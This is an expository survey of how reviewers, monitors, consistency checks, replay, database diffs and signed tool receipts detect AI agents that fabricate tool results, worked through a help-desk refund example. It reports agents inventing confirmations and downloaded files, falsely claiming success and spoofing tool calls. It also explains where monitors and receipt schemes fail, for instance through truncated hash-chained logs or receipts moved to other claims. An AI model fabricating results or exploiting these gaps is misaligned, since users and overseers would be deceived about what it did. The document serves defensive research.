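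In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had a research agent's work written up as a paper, inserted claims that misrepresented the results, and gave eight reviewers an hour to find the errors. Four reviewers had only the paper and the agent's code. They reported 21 problems in total, but only one matched an inserted error, an average of 0.25 per reviewer. The other four could also question a model that searched the complete record of the research, and they found an average of 3.50 inserted errors each.

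The groups had only four members each, and the second had a model's help as well as the record, so the study can't show which mattered more. A companion experiment separates the two by testing a model auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the record. The auditor had to identify the 25 false claims in a list of 50. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that it flagged. It scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 without it. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the model must have missed most of the false claims when it had only the report.

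Even with a full record, reviewers could still miss a false result when the evidence was hard to find. In tests with another research system's records, only three of six audits found that a coverage figure in a report had been inflated from 44.3% to 58.7%. The true number was in a file that the dataset summary referred to, but not in the summary itself.

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested a harder question and additional facts separately. The study began with a historical archive's search tool, which fetched at most 20 documents and then reported "Found 20 document(s)", even for a year with 4,772 matches. Some agents concluded that the archive held only 20. The tool's reply was genuine but misleading. A verifier who sees only that reply is in much the same position as someone reading a fabricated result, because the text supports the agent's claim and the contrary evidence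 is elsewhere.

Jeffries had two models from companies other than the agent's developer judge each of 46 false answers that agents had given after misleading replies of this kind. The table shows how often the models accepted them.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% accepted | 61% accepted |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% accepted | 0% accepted |

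Asking the verifiers the more demanding question helped only when they also had the facts. Giving them the facts alone was not enough, partly because a verifier asked only whether the tool output supports an answer can reasonably ignore anything else. The verifiers included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they probably did not fail for lack of capability.

Experts can therefore do better when their expertise includes the relevant facts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a case from its own preparation. Claude Fable 5, which was helping to review the paper, presented accurate tables from the experiment's result files along with three unsupported claims about the paper's structure. The real and invented parts did not obviously differ in tone or confidence. Human scrutiny exposed the invented claims, presumably because someone who knew the paper could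 check them. A newcomer who verified the tables might have trusted the rest of the response more.

People may also notice crude patterns that models overlook. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), an AI reviewer assesses a manuscript with fabricated data in which every result ends in the same digits. The paper describes this pattern as highly obvious to a human reader, yet only Claude Opus 4.7, running in the Claude Code harness, detected it. Suspicion is much more useful against fabrications like this, where the evidence is visible in the numbers, than against a single believable account balance.

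Fabrications are also fairly easy to catch when the real tool reply is visible. The judge in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* sees the agent's answer, the tool's unusable reply, and a description of what the tool can do. In a validation sample of 30 answers, it found all 10 fabrications, and its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.89 on answers within the tool's scope. With only ten fabrications, the true detection rate could be as low as about 72%, but even that is far better than most readers did with only a plausible text. In the refund example, the judge would see "server error" beside the claim that the new balance is $50.50. If the agent had written the confirmation itself, the judge would see a matching balance, but could not rely on the match without a way to tell whether the reply came from the harness.

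## Checks on consistency and state

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a result is real by looking at it can compare it with other lines in the transcript, recorded tool output, a fresh calculation, a repeated call or the system's own data. A comparison tends to catch more fabrications if it uses facts the agent did not have when it wrote the result.

### Six checks on one refund

Suppose the help-desk agent looked up the balance of $12.00 but never called the refund tool. Instead, it wrote its own confirmation for order 4417 with a new balance of $50.50, although the balance in the database is still $12.00.

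| Check | What the reviewer compares | Does the invented confirmation pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The reply's fields with the tool's documentation | Yes |
| Agreement within the transcript | Amounts, identifiers and times with one another | Yes. $12.00 plus $38.50 is $50.50. |
| Presence in an observation | Each stated value with what the tools returned | No. No tool returned $50.50. |
| Recomputation | The stated result with a new calculation from recorded data | Yes. The sum is correct. |
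| Replay | The stated result with the reply to a repeated call | It depends on which call the reviewer repeats. |
| Before-and-after comparison | The system's data at the start and end of the run | No. The balance has not changed. |

The checks are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but here recomputation misses a fabrication that the simpler search for $50.50 in the tool output catches.

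A format check catches broken JSON or a missing field. An agent that has a real reply to copy will rarely fail it, and the check doesn't apply to an ordinary sentence such as "Your new balance is $50.50."

The order number should also stay the same throughout the transcript, and the refund should carry a later time than the lookup that preceded it. The most useful consistency check is to read back what the agent says it wrote. A genuine balance lookup after the supposed refund would return $12.00 and contradict the agent. Reading back does not help when the agent has stored content it fabricated. The agents that wrote fake documents in place of failed downloads could read those files back, and the contents exactly matched what they had written.

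Searching the observations for a value works only if everything in the reviewer's copy is real tool output. If the harness let the agent write its own observation, $50.50 will be in the record. Signed records are one way to rule this out.

A refund is hard to check by replaying the call. If the reviewer restores a copy of the database to its earlier state and issues the refund there, the tool returns exactly the confirmation that the agent invented. This proves that the agent guessed the output correctly, but it doesn't prove that the customer got the money. Repeating the call on the live system would pay the refund. Repeating the balance lookup is safer, and it returns $12.00.

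### Why consistency is harder to forge than appearance

A balance looks plausible if it falls anywhere in a wide range. There are 20,001 possible amounts from $0.00 to $200.00, and a casual reviewer might accept almost any of them, but only one agrees with both the earlier lookup and the refund. Each further relation that a reviewer tests is another chance for the fabrication to fail. If a forgery satisfies each of *k* independent relations with probability *p*, it satisfies all of them with probability

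*P*(all hold) = *pᵏ*

With *p* = 0.95, the forgery passes five relations about 77% of the time and 20 relations about 36% of the time.

Genuine results also fail such tests occasionally, because of rounding or a change not recorded in the transcript. If a genuine result fails each relation 1% of the time, about 18% of genuine results fail at least one of 20. A reviewer who rejected every result with a failure would then accept 36% of fabrications and 82% of genuine results. If 5% of results were fabricated to begin with, this would lower the share to about 2.3% of accepted results, but it would also produce many false alarms.

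The calculation overstates how well the check works, because real relations are not independent. The balances in the confirmation and in the message to the customer, and the difference between the old and new balances, all depend on one number. If the agent gets that number right, all of these relations hold. Suppose the 20 relations fall into four groups, each depending on a single value that the agent gets right 95% of the time. The forgery then passes all 20 about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

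Language models make the relations even more dependent, because an agent normally has the earlier transcript in its context when it writes the next line and can copy an invented $50.50 from it. A check that uses only the transcript therefore mostly compares the fabrication with facts that the agent has also read.

Facts the agent never saw are a better test, but only if the reviewer knows them. A reviewer who doesn't know about the customer's $5.00 purchase would reject the real balance of $45.50 and accept an invented one of $50.50.

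### How well emulators keep track of state

Experiments on emulators show how a model can be consistent but wrong. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent play language-model emulations of two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (laboratory work). They then replayed the agent's commands in the real games to see whether they still completed the task.

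| Game | Emulator | Success in the emulation | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Prompted model | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Model with stored knowledge and state | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Prompted model | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Model with stored knowledge and state | 87.5% | 60% |

When the agent played the real games, it succeeded in 93% of ALFWorld tasks and 85% of SciWorld tasks. The prompted emulator therefore made both games look easier than they were. In one ALFWorld run, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the game doesn't support. The prompted emulator reported success and continued coherently, so someone checking the transcript for contradictions would have concluded that the agent had completed the task.

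The better emulator returned a message that nothing had happened and kept the box in the agent's inventory. The agent then found the valid command and recovered. This emulator had both a library of rules and examples drawn from recorded games and an explicit record of the current state. The two emulators differed in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show how much the state record contributed.

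Training can have a similar effect. *From Word to World* (2025) divides the success rate on replay by the success rate in the real environment. For an emulator trained on the games, the ratio was 96% in ALFWorld and 91% in SciWorld. Emulators drifted more in open-ended environments, but starting the emulation from real search results raised the ratio from 56% to nearly 100% with GPT-4o as the agent.

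An agent that invents every tool result after its first fabrication is in much the same position as the prompted ALFWorld emulator. If it goes back to using real tools, the fabrication is more likely to be exposed, because the next real result may contradict it.

Emulators lose track of state over long runs, though slowly. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, Deshpande (2026) compared ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which fill in a reply's blanks in a flexible order. The ordinary models passed 96.1% of automatic state checks in the first five turns and 89.4% after turn 25. The diffusion models' pass rate fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. A reviewer who checks only the start of a long transcript will therefore miss the part where contradictions are most common.

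The errors that Deshpande found also suggest checking for references to things that do not exist in the environment and for corrupted unique identifiers. One ordinary model made such references in 8.7% of turns, compared with 3.9% for a diffusion model. The diffusion model corrupted identifiers more often, in 2.9% of turns compared with 0.6%. In a refund transcript, such an error might turn order 4417 into order 4471. Four human experts gave 100 of the diffusion model's replies an average of 4.75 out of 5 for realism and 4.25 for correct outcomes.

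Models are especially bad at keeping state correct when one call changes several things. Liu and colleagues gave emulators each tool's code and current data. In a larger test with 100 samples for each number of changes, the models predicted the new state exactly in 53–81% of cases with one change, 22–39% with two and only 1–6% with five. Some calls with more changes were easier because the changes were repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. In the original benchmark, extended reasoning raised the best score on calls that changed data only from 23.0% to 24.7%.

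The models most often omitted new records. For calls that made three or more changes, including an addition to the data, 68–79% of the models' wrong predictions left out the addition. Someone reviewing the refund could therefore ask for the new entry in the transaction log as well as the balance. An agent could invent that entry too, but the entry would have to match the real log.

Models get individual events right more often than the relations between them. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models keep a fictional world's data up to date as a story unfolded. For example, a gate might correctly end up open even though nobody had given the guard the card that opens it. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash completed 74.4% of the required items but satisfied only 58.0% of the relations between events. All eight models scored lowest on cause and effect. For the refund, this suggests checking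 whether the agent confirmed that the order was eligible before it issued the money, as well as whether the final balance is right.

A separate record of the state makes an emulator much more consistent. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) identifies invented accounts and transaction amounts as the main failure of prompt-only emulators, and warns that one such fact can spread through the whole conversation. Its remedy is a stored state that accepts a fact only if the scenario contained it or a tool call was authorized to create it. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), replacing the model that tracked the state with the weaker GPT-4o raised the rate of hallucinated tool output from 1.33% to 3.61%. A carefully built emulator could therefore pass most consistency checks, but an agent that fabricates results usually has only its own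 context to rely on.

### Searching the record and recomputing

Developers can automate several of these checks. The veto in Kaynar and colleagues' early monitor rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. They replaced it with a cascade of four stages, the first three of which run as ordinary code.

1. Grounding: the code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
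2. Surface: if the answer contains no checkable value, as in "The refund is done", the code asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
3. Recomputation: for a sum, average or count, the code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the two differ. This runs before a grounding objection takes effect, because a correct total often appears in no tool output.
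4. Drift: a language model checks whether the answer addresses a materially different question from the one the user asked.

After an objection, the agent receives a correction and can revise its answer once, so a false alarm need not destroy correct work. In the refund example, the grounding stage would object to "I have refunded $38.50, and your new balance is $50.50", since the only balance any tool returned was $12.00. If the agent added "up from $12.00", the answer might pass because it would contain one value that a tool had returned.

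| Version | Correct answers | Fabrications | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Monitor without the drift stage | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The full monitor thus removed more than a third of the fabrications and increased the number of correct answers. The cascade was not the only cause, because the monitor also called Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 6.4 times per run to review the agent's steps after an error and suggest corrections. The benefit varied by agent. Llama-3.1-70B's correct answers rose from 33% to 55%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 5.7 percentage points as its fabrications fell by 6.9 points. The recomputation stage rejected some correct answers because it misinterpreted tasks that asked for a derived figure, such as a converted total.

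The monitor helped much less when a tool returned partial data. The fabrication rate fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift stage, it was 40.7%. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 monitored runs with this fault, because it engages only after an error and a truncated reply doesn't show one.

The cascade would also have missed the $32,000 revenue total that an agent calculated from half the rows. Recomputing the total from those rows gives the same figure, which comes from real tool output and answers the user's question. A reviewer would need a fact from outside the reply, such as the number of rows in the complete file, to find the error.

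A stricter search rule can easily do more harm than good. Gurram tested a monitor that withholds suspicious answers while the agent is running. It has three layers:

- Tool errors: it withholds the answer after a second failed or invalid call.
- Uncertain language: it logs words that suggest doubt but takes no action.
- Number matching: it withholds the answer if any number in it appears in no observation.

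The rule for tool errors worked fairly well with GPT-4o-mini. Of the 139 answers it withheld, 85% were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. The number-matching rule withheld 62 answers, and only 24% of those were wrong, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. One reason is that the rule treated list numbers and parts of dates as claims. If the help-desk agent wrote its report as a numbered list, the "2." alone could trigger the rule.

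These percentages come from the unreliable text-matching score, but the monitor as a whole did even worse under Gurram's more accurate validator. Of the 186 checkable tasks on which the monitor withheld an answer, the same agent without a monitor had answered 100 wrongly. A random selection of 186 checkable tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of that gap reflects variation between the two runs, but the monitor did not reliably select wrong answers.

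The monitor took only about 7 millionths of a second per run, but it could not detect fabrication when the agent had made no call, since there was no observation to compare with the answer. Kaynar and colleagues' grounding stage flags an answer only if none of the main values appears in the record, so it can miss a fabrication that sits beside a genuine value. The other search rule, Gurram's, is stricter and flags an answer if a single number is missing, so it stops many correct answers.

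### Checking the call as well as the answer

A value can appear in the record and still come from the wrong call. If the agent looks up the wrong customer and reports a balance of $50.50, a simple search of the record finds that number without revealing the mistake. Gurram's validator, which scores runs after they finish, avoids this problem by comparing each run with a specification of what the agent should have done. It has four components, and an answer must satisfy all of them.

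| Component | What must be true | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent executed every required call, in the right order where order matters. | The refund tool ran. |
| Parameters | The calls used the correct arguments. | The call named order 4417 and $38.50. |
| State | The successful changes are exactly the required ones. | There was one refund and no other change. |
| Answer | The required values are present, and the correct observations support every value stated. | The refund tool returned the balance of $50.50. |

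The invented confirmation fails the tool and state checks, even though its balance matches what the tool would have returned. Checking only the answer is more lenient. Of the 1,040 runs that Gurram scored both ways, the answer check accepted 49.4% and the full validator 41.5%.

The parameters component uses the arguments that the harness executed, which matters when something has changed them. In Gurram's experiment with corrupted arguments, 286 runs went from correct to wrong, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. An agent that asked about London and received Manchester's weather could report a temperature that was in the record and still be wrong.

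The validator depends on an accurate specification. The benchmark's files listed the correct calls for each task, but in 360 of 945 checkable tasks that list contradicted the user's request, so Gurram derived the correct calls from the request instead. With the original lists, the agents' measured accuracy would have been 27.5% rather than 46.8%, mostly because of errors in the test. A company that wants to check open-ended work this way would have to write down what each request requires, which is much harder than doing so for a fixed set of task templates.

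### When replay works

The validator also needs the results the tools should have returned, which Gurram obtained by running the calls again. The replay reproduced all 10,396 logged observations from the tools that keep no stored data. It left out the dates in weather forecasts, which depend on when the tool runs. An invented observation would have to match the replay exactly to pass this test.

This perfect result depends on the tools drawing their values from a random generator seeded with the call's arguments, so identical calls return identical values. In the notation of Pysklo and colleagues, a tool's output depends on both the request *r* and the state *S*. A replay is a fair test only if both are unchanged. Gurram could not replay the calendar this way because several runs shared its data, so he used the observation the agent had received from the correct call.

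Most real services are more like the calendar. A search engine may return different pages an hour later, and a customer's balance changes with every purchase. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove fabrication. A reviewer can restore the old data first, as in the tests of Lark app emulators, but this requires a saved copy and control of the system. Even then, timestamps and newly generated identifiers will differ, so the comparison has to leave them out.

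Replay can also reproduce an error. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, a tool that returned partial data did so again when the agent repeated the call. A reviewer who replayed the revenue query through the same faulty tool could get the same half of the rows and confirm the total of $32,000. Reading the file through a different program would be a better test.

### Comparing the data before and after

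A direct comparison of the data avoids relying on replies. For their benchmark, *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo and colleagues built copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They save the database tables before and after each run and compute three sets of changes:

- Added rows: those in the later copy but not in the earlier one.
- Deleted rows: those in the earlier copy but not in the later one.
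- Modified rows: those with the same identifying key but different contents.

Each task comes with statements about the changes that should appear. For the refund, one such statement might be:

```json
{"diff_type": "updated", "entity": "customers", "where": {"id": 208, "store_credit": 50.50}, "expected_count": 1}
```

The check requires exactly one updated customer row, with the right customer and balance. If the agent invented the refund, the list of changes is empty and the check fails. The wording of the agent's confirmation doesn't affect the result.

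The benchmark also penalizes changes nobody asked for. Every change must match one of the task's statements or involve only fields the task explicitly excludes, such as the time of the last update. If the agent refunds order 4417 and also deletes another customer's record, it scores zero for the task. Pysklo and colleagues contrast this with τ-bench, an earlier benchmark that checks whether the intended data is correct but not whether the agent damaged anything else.

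Nine models without documentation for the services scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 over 224 tasks. These scores measure how much of the required work the agents did. They don't show how often agents lied about it, because an agent that honestly reports a failed refund leaves the same unchanged balance as one that invents a success. To find fabrications, a reviewer has to compare what changed with what the agent reported. This comparison would expose the false claim in the Box run where Claude Haiku 4.5 received empty replies and declared the files organized.

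The method is harder to use on a live system, where other people change the data during the run. If the customer spends $5.00 in that time, the final balance is $45.50 and the statement above fails, even though the refund went through. The purchase would also count as an unexplained change. A better test would be to look for a new transaction of $38.50 linked to order 4417, which later purchases don't affect. The reviewer also needs database access, which a company may not have when an outside firm runs the service.

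A state check can confirm that a change happened without confirming that it was justified. The agent that never verified a flight booking did create two calendar events. Comparing the calendar before and after would therefore support its claim that it added the events, but not the flight details in them.

Calls that only read data leave no changes for the comparison to detect. The state component of Gurram's validator therefore has no effect on read-only tasks, and validation depends on the other three components. If the agent skips the first balance lookup and invents the $12.00, a reviewer can check the figure by repeating the lookup, provided the data has not changed since. But if the invented balance happens to be correct, the repeated lookup will return the same figure, and only a record of the tool calls can show that the agent skipped the lookup.

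## Execution records and effects outside the transcript

An agent can invent a refund confirmation in which every figure comes from the transcript, but writing it doesn't add a tool call to the harness's log or credit the customer's account. A reviewer can check the log and the account without judging how realistic the confirmation looks.

### Who wrote the line

The harness handles the model's text and the tools' replies separately, so it can record which is which. Here is the log of a run in which the help-desk agent looked up the balance and then invented the refund:

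```
1  agent    call_01  get_balance {"customer_id": 208}
2  harness  call_01  {"customer_id": 208, "balance": 12.00}
3  agent    text     {"order_id": 4417, "status": "refunded", "amount": 38.50, "new_balance": 50.50}
4  agent    text     I have refunded $38.50, and your new balance is $50.50.
```

Line 3 matches the real tool's reply character for character, but the agent wrote it, and the log has no refund call. A program can establish this without assessing the figures by looking for an entry from the harness with the right tool, the right arguments and a successful reply. A refund call for order 4471, or one that the tool refused, would not support the claim.

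The log records whether a tool ran, but recognizing that the agent has claimed a result is harder because the program has to interpret prose. Gurram's rule missed about a third of the fabrications at this step, although a model judge agreed with 96.4% of the cases the rule flagged. For a narrow task such as handling refunds, a company can avoid most of this problem by holding back every reply to a refund request unless the log contains a successful refund. That would also hold back honest reports of failure, which a person could then release.

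A guard that looks for the usual form of a fabrication is less dependable than a harness that records whether a tool ran, because the harness doesn't have to recognize the fabrication in the text. *AgentAM* (2026), a study of an agent for metal 3D printing, tested a model without its tools. In about 80% of runs, the model wrote a fabricated tool call as text. The guard searched answers for tool-call markup and for values like those the tools normally supply, and it blocked all 612 answers that contained the markup. With more neutral prompts, it blocked 11–12% of answers. Under one of those prompts, 16% of answers gave a substantive result without disclosing that the tool was unavailable.

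The authorship check is useless to a reviewer who sees only a summary. Guo, Liu and colleagues build this into their definition of upward deception:

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

Here *g* is the user's goal, *R* is the agent's final report, *τ* is the full record of the run, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds when the report indicates success and the record indicates failure. Someone who receives only *R*, which is line 4 in the refund log, can't evaluate the right-hand side.

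The evidence can also disappear when somebody pastes the transcript into a document without the "agent" and "harness" labels, because line 3 then looks as genuine as line 2. Sometimes nobody keeps the log. For 12,673 of the 33,583 runs that Gurram rescored, only the final answer and the number of steps survive.

Delegation causes a subtler problem. If the main agent hands the refund to a second agent, the harness returns the second agent's report as a tool result. The main log correctly records the report as coming from a tool call, but a model wrote it, so the reviewer also needs the second agent's log.

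### How a receipt works

An ordinary log is a text file, so a reviewer who receives a copy has to trust everyone who could have edited it. A receipt adds a signature that the model cannot produce. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that works as follows:

1. The model requests a call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness computes a hash of the arguments and another of the raw output. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if anyone alters a single character.
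3. It records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few key facts, such as a sender or a price.
4. It signs the record with a secret key.
5. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key. In its answer, it must label each claim with its source and cite the receipt.
6. A checking program looks up each cited receipt, verifies the signature and compares the recorded facts with the claim.

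The signature is

*s* = HMAC(*key*, *id* | *tool* | *H*(*input*) | *H*(*output*) | *time*)

where *H* is the hash and HMAC is a standard way to combine a hash with a secret key. If the help-desk agent cites a receipt for a refund that never ran, the lookup finds nothing. If the refund ran and the agent reports a balance of $60.50, the claim conflicts with the recorded $50.50.

The printed formula leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Under that formula, someone who could edit a stored receipt could change "3 emails" to "5 emails" without breaking the signature. To catch this, a reviewer would have to recount the emails in the raw output, which the signature does cover.

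Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic responses in four languages, of which 1,200 contained an error he had inserted and 600 were clean. The system caught 94.2% of fabricated tool calls, raised false alarms on 4% of clean responses, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing its answers caught only 38% of the fabricated calls. Basu's rates would cut fabrications from 5% of results to about 0.3% of accepted results, by the earlier formula for what a review adds.

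Results may well be worse with real agents, because the inserted fabrications cited call identifiers that did not exist, which are the easiest kind for a lookup to catch. Even so, 5.8% went undetected, which is odd because Basu describes this detection as deterministic. An agent that writes "I have refunded $38.50" cites no identifier, so the program has to detect that the sentence needs a receipt, the same difficulty that limited Gurram's rule. Models also omitted the required labels in roughly 8–15% of responses, all of which the system treated as unsupported.

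The paper has a single author and some visible mistakes. It reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but its rates for the six equally common types of error average 87%. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200, so they can't be simple counts from one run. The reference list also credits AgentHarm, a safety benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, to Ruan and colleagues, who wrote ToolEmu. The mechanism uses standard cryptography and doesn't depend on these figures, but 94.2% is a weak basis for predicting a deployed system's performance.

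### Attaching the receipt to the right claim

An agent can cite a genuine receipt for a false statement. Suppose it refunds order 4417, then tells a different customer that their refund has gone through and cites the receipt for 4417. The signature is valid and the tool did return "refunded", but for another customer's order.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, designed a receipt that prevents this kind of swap. It records the characters at which the claim starts and ends in the agent's output, which passage supports it, the version of the source, and the sequence of events that led to the answer. A combined hash covers all of these, so moving the receipt to another claim changes a value that the checker recomputes.

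The design caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempted substitutions. It caught 99.2% of receipts moved to a different claim, whereas a citation and an execution log stored separately caught only 18.0%. Giving the citation and the log a shared run number raised that to 22.7%. A company that keeps good logs and asks its agents for citations may therefore be unable to show that the two belong together.

A correctly attached receipt may still not support the claim, so Hu and colleagues test support separately. Their simplest test accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the cited passage. If the passage is "The refund was approved" and the agent writes "The refund was not approved", four of the five words match and the claim passes. All 16 claims the team wrote to exploit this weakness passed, although the system rejected all 144 receipts with altered hashes, quotations or other structural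 faults.

The word-matching test accepted 32.3% of the unsupported claims in a set of 384 claim-passage pairs that independent annotators had labelled. A stricter test that also checked for conflicts accepted 7.3%. Someone still has to judge whether the agent has interpreted the evidence correctly.

### What the signature leaves open

A signature shows that the key holder vouched for a record, but not that the record is true or complete. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) examines this gap with a system for Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Before a call runs, CATP records the decision to allow or refuse it. A CATP receipt for the refund would show that the monitor permitted it, even if the payment service never received the request. In one test, Codex carried out an allowed file edit but issued no event afterwards, so the log held only the permission.

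Zhou also signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to; a receipt might read "allow" where the log reads "deny". The verifier initially accepted five kinds of contradiction, because it checked the signature but didn't compare the contradictory fields with the log. After Zhou added the comparisons, the verifier gave the expected verdict in all 13 test cases, up from eight. He held the signing key, so these were not forgeries by an outsider, but a faulty signing program could produce the same kind of record by accident.

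Execution records can lose information before they are signed. The software that translates Codex's calls for CATP joined a command's separate arguments into one string. Two commands that print different text, "a b" and "ab", therefore produced identical records, which no later signature check could tell apart.

Missing entries are the most serious problem for the authorship check, which treats the absence of a call as evidence of fabrication. CATP links its log entries in a chain:

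*h*ᵢ = *H*(*entry*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

The hash of each entry depends on the one before it, so editing entry 100 breaks the chain, but deleting the newest entries leaves a valid chain. Zhou cut a 600-entry log to 550 entries and then to 350, and the local check accepted both. An auditor who separately kept a checkpoint from entry 400 would detect the cut to 350 but not the cut to 550. If entry 580 recorded a genuine refund, either cut would make an honest agent appear to have invented the result.

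The company that runs the agent usually controls the harness, the key and the log. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that it could rewrite the evidence, and proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt. In the refund example, the payment service would sign a record of the call with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge that record. The cryptography takes about 0.45 milliseconds per call, but the payment service has to agree to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

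A public log of the service's receipts could withhold ten of an agent's twenty receipts, and the ten it returned would still pass verification. A missing receipt is therefore strong evidence that no refund was made only if the owner can establish that the log returned everything. A dishonest service could also sign a false record.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a compromise that creates records without the service's cooperation. A separate component has to sign every call that requires the agent's credentials, so it can record each one with a key that the agent never holds. For actions that need no credentials, such as editing a local file, the component relies on the harness's report and notes this in the record. An administrator can switch the component off, but this leaves a detectable gap.

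### When an honest record describes a call that did nothing

A tool call can run and report success without changing anything. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested commands that ask a question before they act, such as whether the user really wants to delete a file. When no terminal is attached, seven of the eight harnesses they examined close the program's input, so it never gets an answer. In 18 of 156 tests with closed input (11.5%), the program reported success without doing what the command requested; for example, one delete command left the files in place.

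The harness log and a receipt would both support the agent's statement that it had deleted the files, since the call ran and reported success, so the reviewer has to look at the disk. Yang and colleagues' benchmark does the equivalent by checking the final state of each task with a script that the agent never sees. Five models attempted 15 tasks three times each, and in each task a question blocked the required action. With closed input, the agents falsely claimed success in 34 of 225 runs. A classifier that read the transcripts and flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs caught only six of those 34.

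The team's own tool keeps the input open and notifies the agent when a program is waiting for an answer. This reduced the false claims to nine. Many of the false claims therefore came from what the harness let the agent observe, and a stricter instruction about honesty would probably have done little to prevent them.

Suppose the payment service in the refund example keeps a ledger and emails the customer a confirmation, and the agent must save a credit note in the shop's folder.

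| Where the reviewer looks | After a genuine refund | After an invented refund |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service's ledger | One completed credit of $38.50 for order 4417 | No credit |
| Customer's mailbox | A confirmation from the payment service | Nothing, or a message the agent sent |
| Shop's folder | A credit note with the service's refund identifier | No file, or a file with an invented identifier |

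The ledger is the best evidence because the payment service writes it. The reviewer should search by order number, since an identifier supplied by the agent might belong to another refund. The amount, recipient, status and number of credits all need to match. Two credits would suggest that the agent repeated a call that had already worked. The reviewer also has to query the ledger directly, because a result reported by the agent would itself need checking.

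An email is weaker evidence if the agent has an email tool, so the reviewer has to check who sent it. The credit note is weaker still because the agent writes it. It is mainly useful for its identifier, which the reviewer can look up in the ledger.

### Reads, delays and invented files

A balance lookup doesn't create a credit, message or file, though the service may log the request. If the agent skipped the lookup and guessed $12.00 correctly, the customer has the right balance this time, but the agent's next guess may be wrong. Whether the skipped lookup matters therefore depends on what the reviewer wants to know.

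Delayed effects produce false alarms when a reviewer checks for them too early. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reported refunds are invented, and 10% of the genuine ones take more than an hour to reach the ledger. A reviewer who checks after an hour will find credits missing for the 50 invented refunds and for 95 genuine ones, so only about a third of the alarms are correct. Checking those 145 cases again the next day would clear the genuine refunds that had arrived by then, but the 50 customers whose refunds were invented would have spent a day believing they had been paid.

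A statement can also be true when the agent makes it but become misleading later. Yang and colleagues had a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, launch a test program in Claude Code's background mode. The harness ended the program as soon as the sub-agent returned. If the program had been an export, an agent that reported "The export is running" would have been right, but the export would never have finished. A reviewer would need to check for the finished export, because the record of its launch would be genuine.

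Files are hard to verify because an agent can create the file a reviewer is looking for, as agents did with the invented downloads in the upward-deception benchmark. Such a file passes an existence check, and reading it may not expose the fabrication because the text is on the right subject. To check the contents, the reviewer needs an independent copy or a hash from the publisher. In the tasks where the document did not exist online, there was no original to compare with, and failing to find one is weaker evidence of fabrication than finding a mismatch.

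A reviewer can also use the harness log to catch an invented download. A download tool copies a document from the network to the disk, whereas the text of an invented document first appears in the agent's own instruction to write the file. Checking for this extends the authorship check from messages to files. The check would also flag legitimate summaries and passages that the agent had read on a web page and saved. The reviewer can identify the saved passages by searching earlier tool replies for them.

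### Access to the record

All of these checks assume the agent cannot write to the record the reviewer relies on. Basu's system offers no protection if someone steals the signing key. Hu and colleagues assume a trustworthy recorder, and Zhou assumes a trustworthy computer and signer. An agent with broad access to the machine that stores the log and the key could violate all three assumptions. Keeping the log and key on a separate machine and regularly sending a checkpoint to someone outside the team both reduce the risk. Even the payment service's ledger is independent only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to edit past entries.

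*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by staff of the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, found that some agents deliberately spoofed tool calls on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. An agent that invents a result after a failed lookup is an easier problem, because it leaves the harness's record intact.

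The table compares these checks with the ones that rely on the transcript or the system's data.

| Check | What it exposes | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for plausibility | Clumsy results, such as corrupted text | Believable values and totals | Minutes per transcript |
| Consistency within the transcript | Conflicting amounts, identifiers or times | Fabrications that copy earlier values correctly | Little, if a program does it |
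| Searching tool output and recomputing | Values that no tool returned, and wrong sums | Values from the wrong call, and totals from partial data | About 7 microseconds per run for Gurram's monitor, plus many false alarms |
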